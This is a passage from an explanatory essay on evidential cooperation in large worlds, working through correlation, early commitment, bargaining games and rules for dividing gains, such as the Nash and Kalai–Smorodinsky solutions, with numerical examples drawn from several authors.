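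Each agent thinks each of these correlations is equally likely to be perfect or absent, and can pay 10 cents to find out which. The table compares three policies for Alice, assuming that Bob follows the corresponding policy if her choice is evidence about his.

| Alice's policy | She pays on average | She gains from Bob on average | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
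| Send it only if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice does better by checking whether Carol's choice is evidence about her own than by checking whether her own choice is evidence about Bob's. The second check seems more natural, since evidence about Bob's choice is her only reason for sending money. But if she uses it, Bob will check whether his choice is evidence about Carol's, and half the time he will find that it isn't and send Alice nothing. If she uses the first check, Bob will check whether Alice's choice is evidence about his, so he will help her in exactly the cases where her policy made a difference.

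So Alice never needs to find out whom her choice is evidence about, except where that bears on whose choices are evidence about hers. Finnveden calls this "quite wild". He wonders whether it means that agents should go with their first instinct about whom they can influence and never think about it again. He doesn't think that is quite right, and the symmetrical case reassures him because both questions have the same answer there, but he says he is still puzzled.

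Finally, an agent can spoil a deal by learning too much about its own position. Suppose that Alice and Bob are near-copies except in their values, and that only one of them will gain the power to give up 1 unit of value so that the other receives 3. While each has a 50% chance of gaining that power, if both adopt a policy of helping, each gives up 0.5 units on average and receives 1.5. Once Alice learns that she has the power, she knows that Bob can't help her, so she would lose 1 unit by helping him and get nothing back. This may be less of a problem in a large universe, because other agents with Bob's values may have gained power elsewhere, and Alice's choice may still be evidence about theirs.

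Finnveden thinks learning is harmless for an EDT agent that can't bind itself, if the agent's correlations stay the same and it doesn't learn too much about its bargaining position. Such an agent also has less use for evidence about correlations, because its later self will help only those whose choices are evidence about its own choices at that time. It therefore gains nothing by identifying partners that only its present self has.

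### Cooperation as a commitment

Agents in different parts of the universe have very different options, so it is unclear which act by a distant agent corresponds to mine. Nguyen and Aldred respond to this problem by treating the cooperative act itself as a commitment. They say that, according to some unpublished work, the problem is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant.

Nguyen and Aldred suggest that all these agents could make the same abstract commitment, to do their best from then on for the combined values of the agents they do ECL with. My commitment would then be evidence that distant agents make the same one, however different our later actions are. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic that the idea would occur naturally to many kinds of agent and that such commitments are possible. They also hope that agents are in similar enough situations when they consider making one.

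An abstract commitment would relieve some of the pressure to decide early, because the agent would fix its aim but could learn later who its partners are and what they want. The partners would still have to agree on how to combine their values.

Nguyen and Aldred add that it may be necessary to "lock in some commitments early", because an agent's influence over others might shrink with time. In the comments, Nguyen gives two examples of what acting early might protect. An AI could weaken its correlations with other agents before it discovers ECL, so warning it early might help. Our civilisation might also cooperate with others that have not yet built superintelligent AI. Those that manage to give their AIs the values they intended could devote part of their resources to the values of those that fail.

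This second case has the same structure as Alice and Bob's uncertainty about power. A civilisation that already knows it has succeeded has less to gain from the arrangement. Nguyen doesn't know whether people would therefore have to commit before learning how things turn out. Updatelessness might make early commitment unnecessary, because a civilisation that succeeded could recognise what the best policy would have been and follow it retroactively.

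She also concedes that there may be no rush. Someone might think that correlation and updatelessness don't work in a way that makes early action necessary, or that the loss from waiting is real but negligible. Another commenter doubted that people would solve decision theory in time, and preferred to make AIs philosophically competent and let them work it out before deciding anything as consequential as whether to do ECL. Nguyen agreed with much of this. But the plan is risky if the early-commitment argument is right, because an AI clever enough to settle decision theory might by then have learned too much about what other agents do.

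### Whether an intention binds

Another commenter thought that much of ECL's relevance to people depends on the proposed commitment, and doubted that people could make it. Intending to do something is different from making one's later self do it. Suppose someone who intends to keep the commitment later meets an opportunity that is bad for his own values but much better for a broad range of other values. He might take it because of his earlier intention. But would taking it make it true that he had been committed earlier, and so provide evidence that distant agents made the same commitment?

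The commenter thought probably not, but admitted to being confused. On this view, the later self makes a new decision in a particular situation, and his decision is evidence only about agents who reason as he does in similar situations. He already knows whether he has become someone who automatically maximises the broader set of values, so if he hasn't, taking the opportunity can't be evidence that he has.

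People could try cruder methods, such as living among people with different values in the hope of absorbing some of them. The commenter was wary of making an irreversible change based on such a complicated argument. Unlike an ideal agent, a person can't adopt new values on condition that they revert if the argument turns out to be confused. The more specific the method, the less likely distant agents are to face a similar choice, and immersion in a community falls far short of a full commitment. Still, the commenter didn't think the proposal totally implausible, and on balance it made them somewhat more favourable to ECL.

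The objection seems strong for humans. In the helping game, binding myself is worth 0.5 only if I still help after learning what the other agent did. If I merely intend to help, then under EDT I should refuse once I know. The objection is weaker for an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure, or a civilisation that can build its commitment into a successor.

Jim's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) gives another reason to doubt that a person's intentions carry over. Jim argues that human beliefs depend heavily on mood and circumstances, so a person's responses to the same fact, presented differently on two different days, may not be correlated. He thinks even a barely different past or future version of himself might not be correlated with him. He may no longer hold all of these views, and he treats correlation as all-or-nothing, whereas a weak correlation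 could survive such changes and still matter when there are many partners. But if he is right about how fragile correlation is, a person can't count on her later self to carry out a plan just because the two think alike.

### How this differs from a commitment race

An agent in a commitment race gains only if others learn of its commitment before they make theirs. In ECL, an agent only needs to commit before it learns so much that its choice is no longer good evidence of what others choose. If my partner committed to helping me a thousand years ago, I am no worse off than if I had committed first.

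An agent in ECL also wants the others to commit. In the helping game, a partner's commitment to help gives me 3 whatever I do, while in the demand game, a partner's commitment to the high claim leaves me with at most 2. My own commitment to help is welcome evidence that my partner commits too. In a race, the same correlation would make my commitment evidence that we are about to clash.

A commitment race can escalate, because each agent has to move earlier when it expects the other to do so. In ECL, an agent's deadline depends on what it chooses to investigate. It can study what distant agents might value, or how similar their reasoning is to its own, while avoiding evidence of what they decided. Kokotajlo suggests a similar separation for commitment races, in which agents postpone thinking about their adversaries. But an agent that waits in a race may face demands from others that didn't,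 while nobody in ECL can make demands of an agent that waits.

Deciding early is still risky, because the policy may be a mistake. Suppose an agent can either bind itself to help now or think first. With some probability the policy is misguided, and agents who follow it make sacrifices without benefiting one another. Thinking reveals whether the policy is misguided, but it may also reveal what the other agent did, in which case the agent refuses to help. The table uses the same correlation of 0.8 against 0.3 and shows how likely thinking must be to prevent cooperation for committing immediately to be the better choice.

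| Chance that the policy is a mistake | Commit now, for the agent's own sake, if thinking spoils cooperation more than | Best for both to commit now if thinking spoils cooperation more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% of the time | 6% of the time |
| 20% | 50% of the time | 13% of the time |
| 30% | 86% of the time | 21% of the time |

If the policy has more than a one in three chance of being a mistake, the agent should not commit now, no matter how likely it is to learn too much. Below that point, the agent is more reluctant to commit early than would be best for the pair, because the other agent receives the full benefit of its help while it counts only the part that comes back to it through an imperfect correlation. Agents in this version of the helping game are therefore more likely to wait too long, whereas competition in the demand game made them commit when both would have done better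 to wait.

Even so, the chance of a mistake may be high. Jim thinks that people who act on a guess about their partners' values are much more likely to harm their own aims than to gain from cooperation. He quotes Joe Carlsmith, who strongly suspected in 2021 that people who tried this while they understood so little would later see it as a bad mistake, even if they had picked the right decision theory. If the probability that Carlsmith is right is above one third, then under the model it is better not to commit now.

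Someone might try to reduce the risk by making a vaguer commitment. In an exchange published by Schmied, a participant kept a commitment vague to avoid worrying later about having committed to "something crazy". The exchange also included the point that future AIs would be better placed to deal with these questions, because they would be more intelligent and better able to modify themselves. A vague commitment leaves room to correct mistakes, but it also lets the later self decide what the commitment meant. A later self that already knows what everyone else did has a reason to interpret it as requiring very little.

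An EDT agent needs a commitment that lets its successor correct mistakes without dropping partners just because it has learned what they did. Finnveden thinks the successor should work out whom its parent was correlated with, and could use any information that isn't a consequence of the parent's own choice. He doesn't know exactly what algorithm would do this. He also doesn't know a good algorithm for stopping the successor from abandoning a deal once it learns that it is in the stronger position, but he doesn't expect that problem to be very difficult.

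## How far a choice is evidence about agents with other values

Suppose that in the demand game my high claim is evidence only about other people with my values. If I claim high, I should then expect them to claim high more often across the universe, while their partners behave as they would have anyway. If most of those partners make fair claims, this is good news for me, because anyone who claims high against a fair claim gets 8 instead of 5, so this kind of correlation gives me no reason to claim less.

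If my decision to help agents with other values is evidence only that agents who share my values do the same, that evidence gives me no reason to help. We would all give up resources, and our values would gain nothing in return. ECL therefore requires a choice to be evidence about agents with other values. How much ECL can restrain a bargainer depends on how strong that evidence is compared with the evidence about agents who share the bargainer's values.

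### The case for broad correlation

Oesterheld holds that rationality does not determine an agent's goals. He applies this view to the decision whether to cooperate, and claims that agents with different values are correlated in making it. He accepts that without this correlation there would be no need to cooperate with agents whose values differ from one's own, except where coordination is concerned.

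Hofstadter's game assumes this correlation. It illustrates what follows if agents with different aims reason similarly, but it can't show how often they do.

Finnveden considers two groups of people who care about the long-run future and have thought about ECL in similar ways. One group mainly wants to bring about a great deal of good, and the other mainly wants to prevent suffering. Suppose someone in the first group benefits the second group's values. Her choice is evidence that distant people with her values do the same, at some loss to her own values. It is also evidence that distant people with the second group's values benefit hers. Finnveden concludes that if it is equally strong evidence of both, she should be about as willing to benefit the other group's values as her own.

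He sees a good reason to think it might be. The argument for ECL is almost the same whatever a person values, so people in the two groups who accept it go through the same steps.

But he also gives a reason for doubt. A person learns how others respond to such arguments mostly by seeing what they do. Her own choice may add evidence mainly about agents who are especially like her, in situations especially like hers, and sharing her values may be an important part of being like her.

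Finnveden is quite uncertain, but his impression is that his choices are somewhat weaker evidence about people with other values than about people who share his, though not hugely weaker. Allowing for his uncertainty, he judges the evidence to be at least 10% as strong, which would mean giving their values at least 10% of the weight he gives his own. This lower bound is a rough judgement that he doesn't derive from data.

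He expects less correlation with aliens than with humans, and would be surprised if ECL gave the values of random aliens more than half the weight of one's own. He is less sure that ECL gives people any reason to benefit distant AIs whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended. These AIs' minds and the decisions they face probably resemble ours less than those of evolved aliens do.

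Finnveden's argument about shared steps also applies to bargaining. Someone who reasons that most partners will yield, and that she should therefore claim a large share, isn't relying on any particular values, so her partners could reason the same way about her. But their conclusion depends on how readily they expect her side to yield, and the two sides may have had different experiences of how readily others yield. Agents could therefore be strongly correlated in deciding whether to do ECL but only weakly correlated in what they claim.

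### The case that correlation follows values

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AIs do, and thinks the same doubt probably applies to advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. When he shared the critique on a forum, he wrote that it "basically holds up", though he considered other topics more important.

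Jim argues that if two agents' decisions are linked, the most likely reason is a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. He adds that whatever shaped their reasoning probably had a large influence on their values too. The agents linked to a particular person are therefore not a representative sample of everyone willing to cooperate. He concludes that they either roughly share her values or have values that she can hardly predict. He says that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

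To support the first step, Jim argues that a common decision theory isn't enough to link two agents. They must also draw similar conclusions from the same evidence and have encountered similar enough evidence. He imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. One opponent is Alice before lunch, and the other is a random cooperator from elsewhere in the universe who shares no origin with her. Jim expects everyone to bet that her earlier self is more likely to be linked to her. He compares this to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which is usually due to common descent, although evolution occasionally produces the same result twice.

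Alice might accept all this and still try to help the linked agents who don't share her values. Jim replies that these agents wouldn't be typical cooperators either, since only a few narrow paths could have led them to reason as she does. She also has no reliable way to estimate how many of them there are. She could run simulations to predict which values agents on those paths would end up with, but he thinks sufficiently accurate simulations would use more resources than she could hope to gain. In his view, she should assume that ECL doesn't change her priorities until someone gives her a good reason to think otherwise.

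The lunch example makes it hard to deny that correlation is stronger with one's near-self than with a stranger. But people would make the same bet whether the correlation with the stranger were half as strong or a thousandth as strong, and those two cases have very different consequences for ECL.

The comparison with animals also seems weaker at the distances ECL is concerned with. Life in regions that have never been in contact has no common ancestor, so any similarity between Alice and an agent there must have arisen separately. Most of her history would have to happen again to produce a near-duplicate of her, but much less has to coincide for a distant agent to weigh this one argument as she does. Most distant agents who share her values may therefore have come to them through a different history, and it isn't obvious that she is much more correlated with them than with agents who have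 other values. Near-duplicates could still account for most of the correlation, despite being rare, because each is so closely correlated with her. And if the many-worlds interpretation is right, she has many counterparts who share her past.

People with different values can also share an origin. The two groups in Finnveden's example belong to the same species and have thought about the same arguments. Jim's argument therefore gives Alice less reason to discount other humans than to discount aliens or AIs.

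Another reply is that a weak link to each stranger is enough if there are very many strangers. Nguyen and Aldred consider two ways an agent's influence could be small: its choice might slightly raise the chance that each of the others cooperates, or there might be only a small chance that its choice is linked to any one of them. The effects add up in both cases, as long as the links in the second case are fairly independent. They borrow an illustration from Oesterheld, in which each ball in a box of a million has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, so we can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls.

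The reasoning fails if the agent is probably linked to nobody and has a small chance of being linked to everybody. Disagreement about values may create this situation, because reasoning could carry over from one set of values to another for nearly all strangers or for almost none. Suppose someone arrives at 10% by giving a one in ten chance to equal correlation and a nine in ten chance to none. The chance isn't tiny, but she should expect either a great deal of help or none.

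### A population of bargainers

None of these writers calculates how strongly the choices of agents with different values must be correlated to restrain high claims, so the following model is not theirs. Suppose that two value systems are common across the universe, and that in each of a great many bargains a supporter of one plays the demand game with a supporter of the other. Supporters care how their values do in all of these bargains.

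Let *x* be the share of agents with my values who claim high, and *y* the share of the others who do. The average payoff to my side is then

5 + 3*x* − 3*y* − 5*xy*.

If I claim high, I should expect *x* to be greater by some small amount *a* than if I claim fair, and *y* to be greater by some small amount *b*. One more high claim on my side gains 3 against a fair claim and loses 2 against a high one, which averages 3 − 5*y*. One more high claim on the other side costs mine 3 if my ally claimed fair and 8 if my ally claimed high, which averages 3 + 5*x*. My high claim therefore serves my values when

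*a*(3 − 5*y*) > *b*(3 + 5*x*).

If nobody claims high yet, the first high claims are worth making whenever *a* is greater than *b*, meaning that they are even slightly stronger evidence about my own side than about the other. Correlation between agents with different values can limit how far high claims spread, but it can rule them out completely only if it is as strong as the correlation between agents who share values.

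If both sides claim high equally often, high claims remain attractive until the share of agents making them reaches 3(1 − *k*)/(5(1 + *k*)), where *k* = *b*/*a*.

The same ratio matters for helping. If the same number of agents on each side play the helping game with the other side, my side loses *a* and gains 3*b* if I decide to help, so I should help only if *k* is more than 1/3. For other favours, the benefit has to be more than 1/*k* times the loss. The table gives both results.

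| Evidence about the other side, relative to my own (*k*) | High claims stay attractive up to a share of | A favour is worth doing if the benefit exceeds the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | No factor is enough |
| 0.1 | 49% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

At Finnveden's lower bound of 10%, nearly half of all agents would still claim high. For high claims of any size, a *k* of 0.1 reduces the share of agents making them by about 18% and the number of clashes by about a third. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but most of the high claims and clashes would remain.

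ECL works better for favours when the benefit is large relative to the sacrifice. Oesterheld's example of giving up a gain of 1 to produce a gain of 100 for others easily passes the test at 10%, but the helping game fails because the benefit is only three times the sacrifice. If Finnveden's lower bound is about right, ECL would therefore support favours that bring large benefits for a small sacrifice, but would do fairly little to discourage high claims.

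The shares in the table match the earlier ones for agents that give their partner's payoff a weight of *k*. When both sides are equally aggressive, a high claim of mine hurts my partner as much as a high claim by someone on the other side hurts my ally. Counting the harm to my ally at a fraction *k* therefore affects my choice in the same way as giving my partner's payoff a weight of *k*.

My exact copies matter to what I should do if my choice is also evidence about agents with other values. When I help those agents, my copies help them too, and my values are served less well. The more copies there are among the agents who share my values, the larger *a* is and the more help I need from the other side to make up for it. Nguyen and Aldred remark that influence over exact copies has no bearing on what to do, because copies share my values. This is true if my choice is evidence only about my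 copies, since they then multiply the gains and losses without changing which is larger.

A larger universe doesn't change the result in the demand game. With a billion times as many bargains, the gains from my side's high claims and the losses from the other side's both grow a billionfold. In the helping game, numbers can matter if the other side is larger than mine. Suppose it is ten times as large, and my choice is a tenth as strong evidence about each of its members as it is about each member of mine. If I choose to help, I should then expect as many extra helpers on the other side as on my own, and they will help my values if they direct their help to my side.

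Finnveden weighs numbers against correlation in this way when he considers suffering. Someone might think that a good future has to satisfy many complex human preferences, but that suffering is bad regardless of them. Distant agents might then be ten times as likely to share her concern about suffering as to share her idea of a good future. Finnveden calculates that if she is on average half as correlated with these additional agents, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable to her.

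The table also depends on both sides being equally aggressive. Suppose nearly everyone with my values already claims high and nearly everyone on the other side claims fair. Claiming high still serves my values as long as *k* is below 3/8. So with a *k* of 0.1, the side that claims high would have no reason of this kind to stop.

The model also assumes that everyone follows EDT, that every bargain has the same stakes, and that *a* and *b* are small and stay the same as high claims spread. If *a* and *b* were large, the additional high claims on both sides would meet each other and cause more clashes. An agent that cared only about its own bargain would ignore the calculation.

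An agent might try to lower *b* by looking for a reason to claim high that would convince only agents who share its values. Oesterheld's argument about self-serving rules seems to apply here too, because the agent's search is evidence that agents with other values are searching for reasons of their own.

### Beliefs that nothing can check

Measuring *k* would help, but it may be impossible even in principle. A writer on acausal trade argues that there is no fact against which to check all of an agent's beliefs about such correlations.

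Suppose that Alice and Bob are programs about to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's code but can't work out what it will do. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar structure, and concludes that Bob will probably cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Her belief in the correlation consists of these two conditional probabilities. She will make only one of the two choices, so the result can be evidence about only one of the probabilities. Nothing will ever show what Bob would have done if she had chosen differently, because each program has only one output.

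Two very capable agents could agree about everything they can check and still disagree about how strongly they are correlated. If they disagree about a mathematical statement, a proof can settle it, and an agent that keeps getting such statements wrong will run into trouble. Agents use the same rules of thumb to think about choices they never make, but mistakes about those choices have no such consequences.

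Agents who use rules of thumb to predict each other could miss a chance to cooperate without finding out. In the writer's example, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. Using her rules of thumb, she predicts that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob considers the same possibility and concludes that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and neither sees a prediction proved wrong.

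Talking might not help. If Alice promises to cooperate when Bob says a certain word, Bob has to judge what her program would do if he said it, and his rules of thumb may give a different answer from hers. Alice could sometimes try cooperating at random, which might reveal an opportunity that both had missed, but a random defection could also destroy cooperation that was working. Agents doing ECL can't learn by experiment, because they never see how distant agents respond.

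The writer is still fairly optimistic about superintelligences and puts the chance that they fail to coordinate for this reason at 20%. For this estimate, the writer assumes that coordination is their only goal and leaves out other problems such as commitment races. The writer doubts that capable agents everywhere will arrive at the same small core of methods for predicting complicated mathematics, but expects the methods that work best on average to be similar enough for coordination to start. However, more complex agents can interact in far more ways, and the evidence available to each agent may not grow as quickly.

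In the demand game, such a disagreement can put someone who believes in broad correlation at a disadvantage against a partner who doesn't. Suppose that 30% of agents on each side claim high. A bargainer who thinks *k* is 0.1 will claim high, because at that value high claims stay attractive until 49% of agents make them. A bargainer on the other side who thinks *k* is 0.5 will claim fair, because at that value the limit is 20%. The first gets 8 and the second gets 2, and neither can tell from the result who was right about *k*.

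### Comparing methods

The same writer suggests a way for allies to settle these disagreements. Suppose two people who both want human happiness are deciding whether to spend a few resources on paperclips. They hope this would be evidence that a distant AI that wants paperclips spends a few of its resources on human happiness. One of them thinks the AI is 90% likely to do so if they make the paperclips and 30% likely if they don't. The other thinks the AI is almost equally likely to do so either way.

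Two people who disagree about the correlation could look for a plan that doesn't depend on it, or average their estimates in some way. The writer prefers to compare the methods behind the estimates. Each person applies their method to many other questions whose answers they can check, and both then give more weight to the method that does better. A more thorough version would take much more work. It would combine both people's methods and observations from the start, so that each method competes directly with all the others.

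For the dispute about values, the two could test how well their methods predict whether people with different aims respond alike to an unfamiliar argument. They would still have to trust that a method that works on humans also works on a paperclip-maximising AI, and on choices that nobody ends up making. The writer accepts that some such trust is unavoidable, and thinks this is probably the best anyone can do.

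Learning more also carries a risk. A method may become good at judging correlations only by taking in facts that include what the distant agent does, and the two people would then have no correlation left to judge. The example sets this risk aside by assuming that the AI is too complex for them to predict.

The proposal also requires people who can talk to each other and compare results, as two humans who disagree about *k* can. A human can't do this with her distant partners, so she has to guess how strongly they think their choices are linked to hers, and they have to make the same guess about her.

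## Whether correlated agents can settle on the same compromise

A person doing ECL has to guess how strongly her distant partners think their choices are linked to hers, and also how they plan to divide the gains. Each partner would prefer some compromises to others, and this kind of conflict of interest drives agents to race in the demand game.

### ECL as a bargaining problem

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem, in which players choose among the outcomes they could jointly bring about and get a default outcome if they fail to agree. He accepts that nobody in ECL actually bargains, but the partners still have to arrive at some compromise. Many of them might independently think of a rule that follows from a few simple principles. Such a rule could be a focal point (or Schelling point), an option that people choose because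 they expect others to find it just as obvious.

The partners also know little about one another, so the full model is a bargaining game with incomplete information. Each player is a civilisation in its own region, with a *type* that specifies its values and what it can do there for every set of values. Players know their own type but have only probabilities for everyone else's. Treutlein assumes that a player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each region. This fits someone who wants to maximise total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness across the universe. He also assumes that all players start from the same probabilities and know this about each other, which he calls unrealistic for humans doing ECL.

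When there are very many players, what an agent achieves in its own region hardly affects its total. The agent benefits from a compromise if it expects to gain more from players with other values than it loses because players with its own values compromise too. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to two equally common sets of values and shows gains relative to everyone being selfish.

| Chance that another player shares one's values | Gain if payoffs grow with the square root of resources | Gain if they grow with the logarithm (a billion units of resources) |
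|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

If returns are square-root, a player who thinks that 90% of the others share its values sees almost no gains from cooperation to divide, so the choice of compromise hardly matters to it. If returns are logarithmic, the gains are large enough for the choice to matter.

### Why the partners need the same weights

Oesterheld proposes a compromise in which all partners maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions (numerical measures of how good outcomes are by each partner's values). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older abbreviation for ECL) describes the same ideal but offers rules of thumb for practice. Treutlein proves that if each partner's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each partner's actions, and everyone uses the same positive weights, the result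 is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If the partners' options vary smoothly and their weights differ, the result is not Pareto optimal.

An example shows why. It isn't Treutlein's, and its numbers are invented. Two agents each control one region, and the two regions offer the same options. In either region, producing *x* units for the first agent's values leaves 5 − *x*²/5 units for the second agent's, where *x* can be anything from 0 to 5. Selfish agents choose *x* = 5 in the first region and *x* = 0 in the second, so each ends up with a total of 5. If both choose the same *x* instead, their totals *u*₁ and *u*₂ satisfy

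*u*₂ = 10 − *u*₁²/10.

This is the frontier, the most the second agent can get for each total the first agent gets. If the first agent stays at 5, the second could get 7.5.

Suppose both agents start from selfish choices, and the first then gives up 0.1 in its own region so that the second gains about 0.2. The second agent can return the 0.1 in its own region by giving up only 0.002, which leaves the first agent where it started and the second better off. Exchanges like this are possible whenever the amount the second agent loses for each unit the first gains differs between the regions. An agent that maximises a weighted sum stops when this amount matches the ratio of its weights, so if the two agents use different weights, such an exchange is always possible.

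### Why not put everyone on a common scale

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. One way to choose them is to put all the utility functions on a common scale and add them up. Oesterheld suggested scaling them to have equal variance, a measure of how widely payoffs vary across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave a player worse off than no compromise would. In his example, the first player can give up 1 to provide 3 for the second, while the second has no way to benefit the first. Their payoffs have equal variance, so the scaled sum is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice. The first player gets nothing in return, so it would stay out of the compromise if it foresaw this.

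No rule could have helped the first player in that case, since the second had nothing to offer. But the problem also arises when both could gain. In the two-region example, each agent's total can range from 0 to 10, so scaling by range gives the agents equal weights, and both choose *x* = 2.5. The first agent gets 5, the same as without a compromise, and the second gets 7.5. Scaling by variance is only slightly better. If we treat every *x* in each region as equally likely, the first agent gains 0.16 and the second gains 2.33.

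Treutlein therefore prefers to choose a division of the gains directly, and only then work out which weights would produce it.

### Three rules for dividing the gains

The Nash bargaining solution (the Nash rule) picks the division that maximises the product of the players' gains over the default. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could have had. The equal-gains rule gives every player the same absolute gain over the default.

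| Rule | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 5 | 5 |
| Scale by range and add | 5 | 7.5 |
| Scale by variance and add | 5.16 | 7.33 |
| Nash | 6.08 | 6.31 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.08 | 6.30 |
| Equal gains | 6.18 | 6.18 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky figures are based only on outcomes that leave both agents with at least 5. Treutlein instead uses the best payoff each agent could get in any outcome, however bad for the others. Here that is 10 for both agents, so his version of the rule gives the same result as equal gains.

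Unlike the other two rules, equal gains gives an answer that depends on the units used for each agent's payoff. Measuring the second agent's payoff in units half as large would double the number for its gains, and the rule would then recommend 6.51 and 5.76 in the original units. Treutlein thinks splitting gains equally makes sense only when the players have a common currency, such as money that is worth the same to each.

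He considers the Nash rule the more likely focal point. It can be derived by requiring a rule to leave no gain unclaimed, treat the players alike, ignore the choice of units, and give the same result if some players keep their payoffs while the rest renegotiate. Models in which impatient players take turns making offers also support it. He also objects that if two of three players share a utility function, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule splits a surplus equally between the two sets of values, while the Nash rule gives two thirds of it to the shared set.

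Treutlein adds that searches for the Nash rule turn up more than ten times as many papers, though he admits this may be because Nash was more famous and published first. How often human economists mention a rule seems weak evidence about which rule other civilisations would choose. A better argument is that a product of gains is simple enough for many civilisations to think of early. Small changes in the problem also change the Nash division only slightly, so partners that picture the situation a little differently will aim at nearly the same division.

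### Dependency equilibria

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody has a reason to depart. In a Nash equilibrium, which is distinct from the Nash rule, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In Treutlein's model, this means everyone serves their own values in their own region. He therefore turns to dependency equilibria, which Spohn introduced in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) to make sense of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus assume that the players' choices don't cause one another, but allow each choice to be evidence about the others.

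A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all players' choices. If a player makes a choice with positive probability, the player's expected payoff *given that choice* must be at least as high as its expected payoff given any other choice.

In the helping game, suppose that with probability 0.99 both agents help, and with probability 0.01 both refuse. My expected payoff is 2 given that I help and 0 given that I refuse. This is not yet an equilibrium, because I refuse with positive probability even though refusing is worse. But we can make that probability as small as we like without changing either expected payoff. In the limit, both agents are certain to help, and this is a dependency equilibrium. We need the small probability only so that the expected payoff given that I refuse is defined.

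Mutual refusal is also a dependency equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one. In the demand game, the condition allows two fair claims, an 8–2 split in either direction, and the outcome in which each agent independently claims high 60% of the time and gets 3.2 on average. It rules out certainty that both will claim high, because an agent that makes a fair claim always gets at least 2.

Cooperation may not be an equilibrium even when players with different values are perfectly correlated. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to have either of two sets of values, and players who share values always act alike. A player who cooperates produces 2 for each set, while a selfish player produces 3 for their own set and nothing for the other. With one other player, cooperating is worth at most 4 and being selfish at least 4.5, because half the time the other player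 has the same values and there is nobody to trade with. With ten others, cooperating can be worth 22 and being selfish as little as 18.

Treutlein then generalises a result of Spohn's that resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. The generalised result is that any set of definite choices that gives every player at least as much as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. To prove this, he constructs beliefs under which a player's departure from the compromise would be evidence that the others were acting selfishly. Unlike in repeated games, nobody has to watch for departures or punish them.

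The Nash compromise therefore qualifies, but many others do too. In the two-region example, every point on the frontier between (5, 7.5) and (7.07, 5) qualifies, as do wasteful outcomes inside the frontier that leave both agents with at least 5. The theorem shows that agents could consistently expect any of these compromises, but it gives them no reason to expect one over another. It also assumes that all the players have the same beliefs about each other's choices, which Treutlein thinks is too strong an assumption for agents that never interact or simulate each other.

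### What happens when the rules differ

In the two-region example, the first agent does better under equal gains and the second under the Nash rule. If the first insists on a total of 6.18 and the second on 6.31, they can't both get what they demand, because giving the first 6.18 leaves at most 6.18 for the second. If they had committed to punishing any shortfall, like the two AIs with different ideas of fairness in Kokotajlo's example, they could end up in a ruinous fight over 0.13 units.

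But an agent doing ECL chooses only what to do in its own region, not a total for itself, and it can carry out that choice whatever its partner does. Suppose each agent applies its favourite rule in its own region. The first produces 3.09 units for each of them, while the second produces 3.04 for the first and 3.15 for itself. The first agent's total is then about 6.128 and the second's about 6.244, which is less than 0.001 below the frontier. Each agent gets roughly the average of what the two rules would have given it.

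Treutlein leaves open how much partners would lose by following different rules. In this example, if the agents produce *a* and *b* units for the first agent's values in their respective regions, the second agent's total falls short of the frontier by (*a* − *b*)²/10. The loss is therefore very small when *a* and *b* are close, and it quadruples when the difference between them doubles.

| What the agents do in their own regions | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
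|---|---|---|
| Both follow the Nash rule | 6.08 | 6.31 |
| First follows equal gains, second follows the Nash rule | 6.13 | 6.24 |
| Each follows the division that gives it all the gains | 6.04 | 6.25 |
| Both are selfish | 5 | 5 |
| First follows the Nash rule, second is selfish | 3.04 | 8.15 |

The third row most closely resembles two high claims in the demand game, which would leave both agents with nothing. The first agent aims for 7.07 for itself and 5 for the second, while the second aims for 7.5 for itself and 5 for the first. In this case, each agent can carry out only its own half of its plan, and they still keep over 95% of the gains they would have had under the Nash rule.

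The example has a gently curved frontier and two identical regions, and mismatched choices can do more harm with other shapes. Treutlein considers two players who can each shift payoff between them one for one along a straight line. Many pairs of choices then add up to the same fair total of 1 each, so the rule doesn't determine which choice either player should make. If the first player chooses 2 for itself and −1 for the second, while the second chooses 0.5 for each, their totals are 2.5 and −0.5. The combined payoff is still 2, but the second player is worse off than the default of 0. Treutlein doubts that this will matter much, because straight stretches that line up exactly should be rare and an even split stands out among the choices.

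### Disagreement about the default

All three rules measure gains from a default, so partners that agree on a rule may still disagree about the default. The natural choice is what everyone would do without ECL, but it is not obvious what that is, and *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions that agents may understand "doing nothing" quite differently.

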